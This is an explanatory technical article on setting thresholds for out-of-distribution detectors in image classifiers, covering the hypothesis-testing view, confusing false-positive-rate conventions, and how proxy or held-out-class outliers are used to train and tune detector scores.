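# Calibrating an out-of-distribution detector from in-distribution data alone, with a guaranteed false alarm rate

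## The decision to be made and its two possible errors

An image classifier assigns any picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on dog breeds will label a photograph of a teapot as a breed, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of catching such inputs before anyone relies on the answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, defines it as detecting test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data, and leaves the meaning of "the distribution" to be decided for each application. When a detector raises an alarm, the system can decline to answer or pass the input to a person.

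Most detectors combine a score, which turns each input into a single number, with a threshold, above which the detector raises the alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) sets out this form. One simple score is the negative of the classifier's highest class probability, so an unsure classifier produces a high score. Another is the distance from the network's internal representation of the input to that of the nearest training example. Here, a higher score always means a more unusual input. Many papers use the opposite sign, and multiplying their scores by −1 and reversing the inequalities converts them to this convention.

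Research has mostly gone into better scores, but a detector also needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Choosing the threshold from examples of both kinds of input is difficult because nobody knows beforehand which outliers will turn up. In-distribution examples are usually plentiful, so it is important to know how well we can choose a threshold from them alone. We can work this out fairly exactly from the theory of hypothesis testing.

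### The detector as a test

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, set the problem up as follows. Call the distribution behind the reference data P. The null hypothesis is that the new input X comes from P, and the alternative is that it comes from anything else:

H0: X ~ P  against  H1: X ≁ P

The detector rejects the null, and so flags the input, when the score s(X) reaches the threshold t. It can go wrong by flagging an in-distribution input (a false alarm, or type I error) or by letting an outlier pass (a miss). Two probabilities describe it:

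- false alarm rate = Pr(s(X) ≥ t) when X comes from P
- power = Pr(s(X) ≥ t) when X comes from Q, the distribution of the outliers

The miss rate is one minus the power. Testers usually fix the tolerable false alarm rate first, derive the threshold from it, and then look for a score with as much power as possible.

Deriving the threshold requires only the null distribution, which is the distribution of the *score* when the input is in-distribution. The null distribution is much simpler than P because each score is a single number, so a histogram can represent it. P is a distribution over images with perhaps hundreds of thousands of pixel values each, and nobody can write it down.

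Suppose the owner of an image classifier accepts false alarms on 5% of in-distribution inputs and has set aside 1,000 in-distribution images that were not used to train the network or build the score. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for in-distribution inputs, mean 2 for outliers, and standard deviation 1 for both. The threshold is then 1.645, because 5% of in-distribution scores lie above it. About 64% of outlier scores also lie above it, so the detector has a power of 64% and misses the other 36% of outliers. A 1% target would raise the threshold to 2.326 and lower the power to 37%, while a 10% target would give a threshold of 1.282 and a power of 76%. In practice, the owner doesn't know either distribution and has no outliers, only the 1,000 in-distribution scores, about 50 of which should exceed 1.645.

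The same rule can be stated more conveniently with p-values. The p-value of an input is the probability that a fresh in-distribution input would score at least as high. In the example, an image scoring 2 has a p-value of 2.3% and an image scoring 1 has a p-value of 16%. Flagging every p-value of 5% or less is the same as flagging every score of 1.645 or more. P-values put different scores on a common scale. Haroush and colleagues note that in-distribution p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the score varies continuously, so a cut-off of 0.05 means the same for a class probability as for a distance. When the null distribution is unknown, a conformal p-value, computed from the rank of the new score among the held-out scores, can replace the exact one. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) points out that this turns any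 existing score into a test.

P-values are easy to over-interpret. The 2.3% is not the chance that the image is in-distribution, which would also depend on how common outliers are. A large p-value is also not evidence that an input is in-distribution, as Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. An outlier that scores 0.3 gets a p-value of 38%, the same as an in-distribution image with that score.

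### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Perhaps the most common metric in the literature, after the area under the curve (discussed below), is "FPR at 95% TPR", also written FPR95 or FPR@95. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ in which inputs they call positive, so this metric does not measure the same error in every paper.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, calls in-distribution images positive. A true positive rate of 95% therefore means the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images and flags the other 5%. A "false positive" is an outlier that the detector accepts, so the reported false positive rate is the miss rate, or in Lee and colleagues' formulation, one minus the power of the test at level 0.05. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD*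 (2022) uses the same convention.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and defines the false positive rate as the share of in-distribution inputs that set off the alarm at that threshold. Both conventions are still in use, the first in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) and the second in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026).

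| | In-distribution inputs are "positive" | Outliers are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold achieves | flags 5% of in-distribution inputs | flags 95% of outliers |
| What the "false positive rate" measures | outliers missed | in-distribution inputs flagged |
| Running example | 36%, at threshold 1.645 | 36%, at threshold 0.355 |
| Same example, outlier standard deviation 2 | 43%, at threshold 1.645 | 90%, at threshold −1.29 |
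| Data needed to set the threshold | in-distribution inputs | outliers |
| Used by | *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*; Rozumnyi and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues; Mittag and colleagues |

The two figures of 36% are equal only because the two bell curves have the same width. When the outlier scores are more spread out, as in the fourth row, the same detector has a "false positive rate" of 43% or 90%, depending on the definition.

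Papers do not reliably state which class they treat as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers choose in-distribution data, others choose outliers, and some never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while switching between the two conventions, and gives the metrics separate names, FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, mixes the conventions in one paragraph. It defines outliers as positive, then takes the false positive rate at the point where the detector classifies 95% of in-distribution data correctly. Read literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector. Haroush and colleagues define the type I error correctly in their abstract but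 reverse it in a bullet point in their introduction.

This confusion is most harmful in a guarantee. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) guarantees a false positive rate below 5%. The paper calls in-distribution inputs positive, so the guarantee limits missed outliers but not false alarms. A hospital that adopted the method to spare its radiologists needless alerts would have no guarantee about how many they would receive.

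The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, avoids this problem because it stays the same when the labels are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. In the running example, the AUROC is 92%, which makes the detector sound better than its 36% rate of missed outliers does. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but the owner has to use one.

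### Why in-distribution data fixes one error rate and not the other

P is the only distribution in the formula for the false alarm rate, so we can estimate the rate without assuming anything about outliers. The 1,000 held-out images are a sample from P, so the fraction of them scoring above a given threshold estimates the false alarm rate at that threshold. A larger sample gives a closer estimate.

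Power depends on Q, and the held-out images are not a sample from Q. Q can be any distribution other than P, so analyzing P cannot recover it. In the running example, if the mean outlier score falls from 2 to 1, power falls from 64% to 26%, and if it rises to 3, power rises to 91%. The 1,000 scores, the threshold and the false alarm rate are identical in all three cases. No minimum power above zero holds for every Q, because the outliers could all be images that score below 1.645, and the detector would then catch none of them. Magesh and colleagues therefore hold that no theoretical guarantee on power is possible without prior information about the class of possible outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues obtain their bound on missed outliers by having human experts label inputs, including outliers, as they arrive.

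In experiments, the share of outliers a detector misses varies widely with the kind of outlier. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and set each threshold so that 5% of CIFAR-10 test images raised an alarm. ODIN then missed 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% from the scene collection LSUN and 50.9% from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The other detector, a network called SNGP whose output layer takes account of distance from the training data, missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0% of the same three sets. ODIN was therefore better on Tiny ImageNet and SNGP was better on the other two, so which detector is better depends on the outliers.

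Rozumnyi and colleagues report a wider gap on a much stronger network, EVA02-L. They set the threshold from 48,365 in-distribution images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one distance-based score, the detector missed 5.8% of OpenImage-O, a common outlier set, and 65.0% of their own new set of objects that closely resemble the known classes.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

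The null hypothesis is about where an input came from, not whether the classifier labels it correctly. If the network mistakes a blurred photo of a beagle from the usual source for a basset hound, the photo is still in-distribution, and flagging it is a false alarm even if the warning would be useful. A picture from a new make of camera may be an outlier even if the network labels it correctly. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, most of the field uses "outlier" to mean an object from a new class, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes must mislabel. Some work also counts changes in appearance that don't change the class.

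*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats the classifier's mistakes as the target of detection. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and an ideal monitor as one that flags every input outside that set. The scope depends on the network, so retraining the network changes which inputs the monitor should flag, even though P stays the same.

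Magesh and colleagues go further and argue that testing X against P is really outlier detection, whereas out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch untrustworthy outputs. They propose testing the input and its label jointly against the distribution of inputs and model outputs. But the true label is unavailable when the detector runs. They acknowledge that if the model's own prediction is used instead, and the model fits its training data well, the definition again does not involve the model. Their argument is still a reason to compute scores from a network's internal features as well as its final output, which many detectors already do.

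Haroush and colleagues also consider the narrower null hypothesis that the input comes from the class the network predicted. Rejecting it means that the image is either an outlier or misclassified. Testing for both at once raises their bound on the type I error from α to the network's error rate plus α times its accuracy. For a network that is right 90% of the time and a target of 5%, the bound is 14.5%.

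The plain test avoids this by treating every in-distribution input alike. Conventional benchmarks also typically count a model's whole validation set as in-distribution, according to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022). The 1,000 images in the running example likewise include those the classifier gets wrong. If the owner removed those images, the test would have a different null hypothesis, and the 5% false alarm rate would apply only to correctly classified images.

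Rozumnyi and colleagues assembled a new set of outliers from 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that, on inspection, show objects belonging to none of the 1,000 classes. These images are outliers by the usual class-based definition, but they came through the same collection process as the rest of the validation set, so under the hypothesis test's definition they are draws from P. At that rate, a held-out set of 1,000 images would contain about 13 such images, and each one the detector flagged would count as a false alarm.

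## Where detectors depend on outlier data

Setting a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate requires only in-distribution scores, but many well-known detectors require their users to collect outliers first. Developers don't have the outliers that a detector will encounter in use, so they substitute a proxy outlier set, often photographs from another public collection. It has three uses: training the network, tuning a few parameters of the score while the network stays fixed, and choosing the threshold.

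Training and tuning can improve a detector because they change its score, and therefore how it ranks inputs from ordinary to unusual. Moving the threshold doesn't change that ranking. If an outlier scores 0.8 and an in-distribution image scores 1.2, every threshold that flags the outlier also flags the image. In the running example, where in-distribution scores average 0 and outlier scores average 2, a 5% false alarm rate gives a power of 64% whatever data the owner used to set the threshold. Using proxy outliers to set the threshold could lead the owner to a different trade-off between false alarm rate and power, but it wouldn't improve the score.

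The methods and results below date from 2017 to 2024. The error rates are specific to the networks and benchmarks of those years, but the distinction between the three jobs does not depend on them.

### Training the network on outliers

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a term to the loss that the network minimises in training:

average of −log f_y(x) over in-distribution pairs (x, y) + λ × average of H(U; f(x′)) over proxy outliers x′

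Here f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y, so the left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The added term is the cross-entropy between the network's output on a proxy outlier and the uniform distribution over the k classes:

H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)

The loss on the proxy outliers is smallest when each of the k classes receives probability 1/k. With ten classes the minimum is 2.30, while an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives a loss of 4.15. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on the proxy outliers, which raises their score if the score is the negative of the highest class probability. The weight λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the classification loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which they chose using an additional set of validation outliers.

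For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, as the proxy, after removing the CIFAR images. Averaged over several test sets, the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. The proxies did not have to look like the test outliers. For a network that classified house numbers, the proxies were all natural photographs, yet the false alarm rate against a set of icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

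### Tuning the score on outliers

ODIN leaves the network as it is and adjusts two numbers, a temperature T and a perturbation size ε. If z_i(x) is the network's raw output for class i, the temperature enters when the network converts its outputs to probabilities:

p_i(x; T) = exp(z_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)/T)

ODIN then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the network more confident, and scores the shifted image:

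x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)),  s(x) = −p_max(x̃; T)

At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest raw output and the others, which tends to be wider for in-distribution images. To a first approximation, the perturbation raises the log of the top probability by ε times the summed absolute gradient, which also tends to be larger for in-distribution images. Their confidence therefore rises more, and the outliers end up with higher scores.

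Neither T nor ε has an obvious right value. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* describes a search over ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes between 0 and 0.004. For each outlier dataset, the search used 1,000 held-out images from that dataset and kept the pair with the fewest misses at a 5% false alarm rate. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this yields a separate value of ε for each outlier dataset in the benchmark. An owner who doesn't know which dataset the next outlier will resemble can't choose among them.

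Even in ODIN, setting the threshold doesn't require outliers once T and ε are fixed. The paper describes choosing T, ε and the threshold together so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images "under some out-of-distribution image data set", but that percentage counts only in-distribution images.

The Mahalanobis detector has more parameters to tune. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, using a distance that allows for the spread and correlation of the features. With h_ℓ(x) for the features at layer ℓ, μ_ℓ,c for the average of class c and Σ_ℓ for the covariance that all classes share, the distance and the score are:

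d_ℓ(x) = min_c (h_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (h_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)

s(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d_ℓ(x)

The averages and covariances come from the training images, but the weights α_ℓ depend on outliers. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate in-distribution validation images from outliers by their layer distances. They used its coefficients as the weights, so an uninformative layer gets a weight near zero. They also perturbed each input towards its nearest class, much as ODIN does, and tuned the perturbation's size on the same validation images.

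For a ResNet (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers and a 5% false alarm rate, the final-layer distance alone had a power of 54.5%. Tuning the perturbation and layer weights raised this to 96.4%. But the validation outliers were also house numbers, which is the most favourable case possible.

### Choosing the threshold by total error

A developer with a proxy set can also mix it with in-distribution images and pick the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the mixture. With equal numbers of each, the quantity to minimise is:

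total error(t) = ½ Pr(s(X) ≥ t), X from P  +  ½ Pr(s(X) < t), X from the proxy set

The ODIN paper reports this equally weighted sum as a performance measure, but at a threshold already fixed by the 5% false alarm rate. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes choosing ODIN's temperature and perturbation by minimising detection error on a validation set. With a logistic regression like the one in the Mahalanobis detector, flagging every input whose predicted probability of being an outlier is above one half leads to much the same threshold.

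The total error is lowest when the threshold is where the two score distributions cross. Two bell curves of equal width cross halfway between their means. In the running example, proxy outliers with a mean score of 2 therefore give a threshold of 1, and 15.9% of in-distribution images set off an alarm. Proxy outliers with a mean of 4 give a threshold of 2 and a false alarm rate of 2.3%. On the owner's 1,000 held-out images, switching from the first set of proxy outliers to the second reduces the false alarms from about 159 to about 23, with the same images, network and score.

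| How the owner sets the threshold | Threshold | False alarm rate | Missed, if real outliers average 2 | Missed, if real outliers average 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total error, proxies at mean 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Least total error, proxies at mean 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 5% false alarm target, no proxies | 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 0.9% |

The detector in the middle row would have both error rates at 2.3% in validation, but it would miss half of the real outliers if they averaged 2.

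The proportions of the mixture also affect the threshold, so whoever assembles the validation set also sets the false alarm rate, probably without meaning to. If the mixture holds r in-distribution images for every outlier, and the outliers have mean m, the best threshold moves to m/2 + ln(r)/m. At five to one, the ratio that Hendrycks and colleagues used in their evaluations, proxy outliers with mean 2 give a threshold of 1.80 and a false alarm rate of 3.6%, compared with 15.9% for an equal mixture.

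Minimising total error is the right procedure when the proxies resemble the real outliers, the mixture has the same proportion of outliers as the data met in use, and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm. Few owners can be sure that all three conditions hold. Even researchers who train on outliers tend not to use them to set the threshold. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, and Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, train networks on large proxy sets but describe setting the threshold so that the detector accepts a high share of in-distribution data.

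### How much the choice of proxy matters

Training and tuning on proxy outliers are harder to do without, and the choice of proxies can matter. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* states that the choice of tuning outliers for ODIN "appears to be unimportant". For a DenseNet (another standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets, two of them pure noise, gave identical results, because the search settled on the same temperature and the same ε of 0.0014 each time. The exception was a set of patches cropped from LSUN scenes, for which the best ε was 0. The detector missed 14.9% of shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures at an ε of 0 and 7.5% at 0.0014, but on the LSUN patches it missed 8.1% at 0 and 13.8% at 0.0014. All of these figures are far below the roughly 40% that the untuned class probability missed on both sets. The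 choice of tuning outliers therefore makes little difference compared with not tuning at all, but a poor choice can roughly double the miss rate that a good one gives.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found that the best ε varied more when they tested more combinations. They trained every network the same way and compared detectors on 16 pairings of an in-distribution set with an outlier set. For CIFAR-10 networks, the best ε was 0 when the outliers came from CIFAR-100 or SVHN, 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and 0.005 for celebrity faces. The best ε also depended on the amount of training data. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and SVHN as the outliers, it was 0.01 with all the training images and 0.1 with a tenth of them. They warn that a badly chosen positive ε can make ODIN perform worse than the plain class probability. They saw no principled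 way to choose ε without outliers, so they set it to 0 in their comparisons that used no outlier data.

Tuning ODIN on outliers improved its AUROC a lot in some cases and not at all in others. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, tuning raised AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2% when the outliers came from SVHN, but left it at 78.5% when they came from CIFAR-10. These gains are upper limits because Tajwar and colleagues tried every setting on each pair of datasets and recorded the best one for that pair.

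Whether or not the methods could tune on outliers, the better detector depended on the amount of training data. Without outlier data, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairings when the networks had the full training data, but on only 3 when they had a tenth of it. The distance came from a single layer in this comparison because there was no data to fit the layer weights on. When both methods could tune on outliers, the counts were 11 and 6.

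Two small artificial datasets show why no score is best for all outliers. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the data but also far from the boundary between the classes, so the classifier gives them a very high class probability. Class probability therefore has an AUROC of 0% as a score, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary and next to a few stray in-distribution points, and class probability reaches 100% while distance reaches only 32.5%. A developer who used one dataset to choose a score for the other would choose the worse of the two.

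Real proxies are rarely that misleading, but the one Lee and colleagues tested for the Mahalanobis detector came close in some cases. They acknowledged that outliers may not be available for validation, and tried adversarial images instead. These are in-distribution images changed slightly, using the network's gradients, to push the network towards a wrong answer. The table gives the power at a 5% false alarm rate after tuning on each kind of image.

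| Network and in-distribution set | Outliers | Tuned on real outliers | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5% | 62.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |

On some other pairings, using the stand-ins does not reduce performance. Lee and colleagues concluded that their detector keeps its performance without real outliers and even beats ODIN tuned on real outliers. The second claim holds for power in 15 of their 18 comparisons, and SVHN supplies the outliers in all three exceptions. The first claim is too strong, because the detector's power fell from 91.9% to 41.9% in one case. ODIN did even worse in that case, falling from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% that the class probability reached with no tuning.

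The choice of proxy outliers matters in training too. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to in-distribution images, the network learned to detect the noise but got no better at detecting other outliers. Using CIFAR-10 as the proxy set hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network missed an average of 32.3% of outliers over six test sets when trained with 80 Million Tiny Images, and 15.5% when trained with a shrunken version of ImageNet instead.

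### The case for using proxy outliers

Some scores are so poor that no threshold can make them useful, and the score itself has to change. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that assigns a probability to each image, on CIFAR-10 and used improbability as the score. Against SVHN its AUROC was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the model assigned higher probabilities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

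Proxies also helped detectors that already worked. Yao and colleagues compared detectors with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and a 5% false alarm rate. The best detector built without proxies missed 38.3% of outliers on average, Outlier Exposure missed 19.5%, and their own method, which did best, missed 8.5%.

Using proxies this way also carries limited risk. Suppose the owner trains and tunes the detector on a badly chosen proxy set, then freezes the score and sets the threshold from the 1,000 held-out in-distribution images. The bad proxies may greatly reduce power, but they don't distort the false alarm rate, because the threshold still comes from the null distribution of the frozen score. The test itself can even use labelled outliers and remain valid, if the procedure accounts for them.

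The variety of a proxy set seems to matter more than its size. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10, 30 and then 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection that accounts for the rarity of outliers, rose from 78.5% to 85.1% to 85.3%, and further classes barely helped. But cutting 80 Million Tiny Images to 50,000 examples made almost no difference.

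Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They bound a detector's error in use by a sum of terms:

error in use ≤ error on the training mixture + reducible error + shift error + terms for model complexity and sample size + a constant

Good training can shrink the error on the mixture and the reducible error, but not the shift error. Many detectors may be ideal for the in-distribution data and the proxies but differ on everything else. The shift error is the largest disagreement, on the inputs met in use, between any of these detectors and one that is ideal for the real outliers. Adding new classes to the proxy set cannot increase the shift error, because any detector that is ideal for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one, so the pool of candidates can only shrink. The upper bound on the error therefore stays the same or falls.

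This result is weaker than "diverse outliers improve detection". It concerns only the error bound, and the actual error could rise while the bound falls. It compares two proxy sets only when one contains the other, so it doesn't help an owner choose between ImageNet and Tiny Images. It also assumes that every proxy is an outlier, which is doubtful for data scraped from the web.

*ATOM* analyses that last problem in a much simpler setting. Chen and colleagues assume that in-distribution data follow a normal distribution in d dimensions and that the detector accepts whatever falls inside a ball. The ball's centre must be located accurately enough for the detector to work even if an adversary slightly alters inputs. This takes on the order of d/γ² examples from in-distribution data alone, where γ measures the margin between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. It takes on the order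 of d/γ⁴ examples with proxy outliers all around the boundary. For 10,000 dimensions and a γ of 3.2, the outliers reduce the number of examples needed from roughly 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The saving disappears if most proxies lie far away, because good and bad balls exclude them equally well. In-distribution examples hidden in the proxy set do harm, because a good ball is penalised for containing them. Chen and colleagues keep only the proxies near the current boundary and prove that this restores the saving, but the method needs many proxies. In the general case, their proof requires a number that grows exponentially with γ⁴, which is practical only because proxies are so much easier to obtain than labelled in-distribution data.

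Results on large images are more mixed than on CIFAR. Yao and colleagues trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as proxies. At a 5% false alarm rate, Outlier Exposure cut the miss rate from about 70% to 59% on outliers that resemble the known classes. On more distant outliers it missed 55.0%, slightly more than the 54.5% missed by a network trained without proxies. When they blended pairs of proxies into new images to make the set more varied, the detector missed 59.8% of the similar outliers and 48.6% of the distant ones. The added variety helped with the distant outliers, as the theory would suggest, but the detector still missed about half of them.

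## Tuning the score without outlier data

Someone with only in-distribution data has three options: use a score with no parameters, copy published parameter values, or tune on artificial outliers made from the in-distribution data. Few papers work under this restriction. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, reports choosing every detector's parameters by their AUROC on validation data from the OpenOOD benchmark, which include outliers. Its own detector has two parameters, chosen from 80 combinations separately for each of ten ImageNet networks.

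### Scores without parameters, and published defaults

The energy score has nothing to tune. If z_k(x) is the network's raw output for class k, the score is:

s(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

The score is high when no class receives a large output. Many newer detectors alter the network's internal activations before computing it, and most of them add a parameter. ReAct caps every activation at a threshold. ASH sets activations below a chosen percentile to zero, and SCALE multiplies all activations by a factor that depends on a percentile.

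*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) alters the activations without adding a parameter. The method sorts the activations of each in-distribution image by size and averages the sorted lists, which gives a typical value for the largest activation, the second largest and so on. For a new input, it replaces the largest activation with the typical largest value, the second largest with the typical second largest, and so on, which preserves only the order of the original activations.

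They compared this method with ReAct, ASH, SCALE and others, all with optimised parameters, on eight dataset-network pairs. It had the highest AUROC on five. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the usual test network for such methods, it came fifth, with 86.6% against 90.4% for SCALE. On a vision transformer it reached 81.5%, while SCALE fell to 68.6% and one version of ASH to 22.7%. Guglielmo and Masana attribute these failures to negative activations, which many modern networks produce and which distort the ratio that SCALE and this version of ASH use.

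Sometimes a small change to the formula removes a parameter. The detector in *MahaVar* (2026) adds the distance to the nearest class and the variance of the distances to all classes, and tuning the weight between them requires outliers. Dividing one quantity by the other removes the weight. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the ratio had an average AUROC of 88.4%, on par with the tuned sum.

A formula without parameters can still depend on outlier data, because its designers presumably tried several formulas on the standard outlier sets. Published default settings come from the same kind of testing. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, a score based on the gap between the largest raw output and the average of the next largest ones, down to rank N. The paper recommends setting N to 20% of the number of classes because that value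 did well on several outlier sets. Users who copy this setting need no outliers of their own, but they still rely on the ones used in the paper.

Default settings can also fail on a new dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) builds a score from the curvature of the energy function. The method first divides the network's feature vector h by ‖h‖^α, where ‖h‖ is the vector's length and α lies between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, an α of 1 works best, with an AUROC of 92.5%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the same α gives 62.2%, while an intermediate value gives 88.7%.

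Even a new training recipe for the same network can change how well a detector works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, nearly all of which differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. No detector was best on every network. ReAct and SCALE did much worse on networks whose training recipes had raised their accuracy above the standard level. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors on outliers where necessary, so an owner who copied old defaults might get even worse results.

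### Holding out classes

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) began *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* by measuring how much a detector's performance depends on the outliers used to tune it. They tuned several leading detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD and recorded the spread of the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. On both a DenseNet and a ResNet-18, the spread was wide enough to change the ranking of the detectors. The top detector in a published table may therefore rank first because the table's tuning set suited it best.

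Their alternative makes outliers out of the training classes:

1. Choose M classes at random and remove them from the training set.
2. Train a new network of the same design on the remaining classes. The removed classes are now unknown to this network.
3. Draw S balanced samples, each containing images from the remaining classes, as in-distribution data, and images from the removed classes, as outliers.
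4. Repeat these steps for N random choices of the M classes.
5. Search for the detector parameters φ that give the highest average AUROC:

A(φ; M) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j AUROC(φ; network i, sample j)

6. Do all of this for several values of M. Recompute the average for each on fresh samples, and keep the M with the highest result along with its parameters.
7. Use those parameters with the original network, which trained on every class.

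The search in step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting to try based on the results so far. Averaging over splits keeps the parameters from depending on one unrepresentative choice of classes. Choosing M is a compromise, because removing few classes gives little variety, while removing many produces a network unlike the one in use.

Most of the computation goes into retraining networks. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10, using ten splits for each of five values of M. They trained 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200, and 30 per network design for the full ImageNet. They report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, which almost certainly doesn't include training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. The same retrained networks can be used to tune any number of detectors, but they acknowledge that the method could require too much computation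 for large language models or for networks that label every pixel. They tested only convolutional networks.

They compared the method with two kinds of stand-in that are easier to make: images of pure Gaussian noise and adversarial images, which Lee and colleagues had also used to tune the Mahalanobis detector. For each kind, they chose a strength setting from three possible values in the same way as they chose M.

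The comparison covered five detectors. ReAct, ASH and KNN have one parameter each. KNN measures the distance to the K-th nearest training image in feature space. VRA, which removes small activations, raises medium ones and caps large ones, has three parameters. PLF, which reshapes the activations with a more general piecewise linear function, has seven. Five dataset-network pairs gave 27 comparisons for each detector. The table shows how often each kind of stand-in led to the highest AUROC.

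| Detector | Parameters | Held-out classes | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| KNN (three ties between noise and adversarial images) | 1 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| VRA | 3 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| PLF | 7 | 22 | 3 | 2 |

Held-out classes have a clear advantage for the two detectors with more parameters. For PLF on ImageNet-200, the average AUROC was 87.1% with held-out classes, 81.5% with noise and 80.3% with adversarial images. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 80.9%, 67.6% and 80.1%, so adversarial images did almost as well as held-out classes and noise did much worse. Mondal and colleagues suggest that a detector with many parameters can overfit to noise or adversarial changes. They write that held-out classes gave the best PLF result on all five outlier sets for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but their figures show this for only three.

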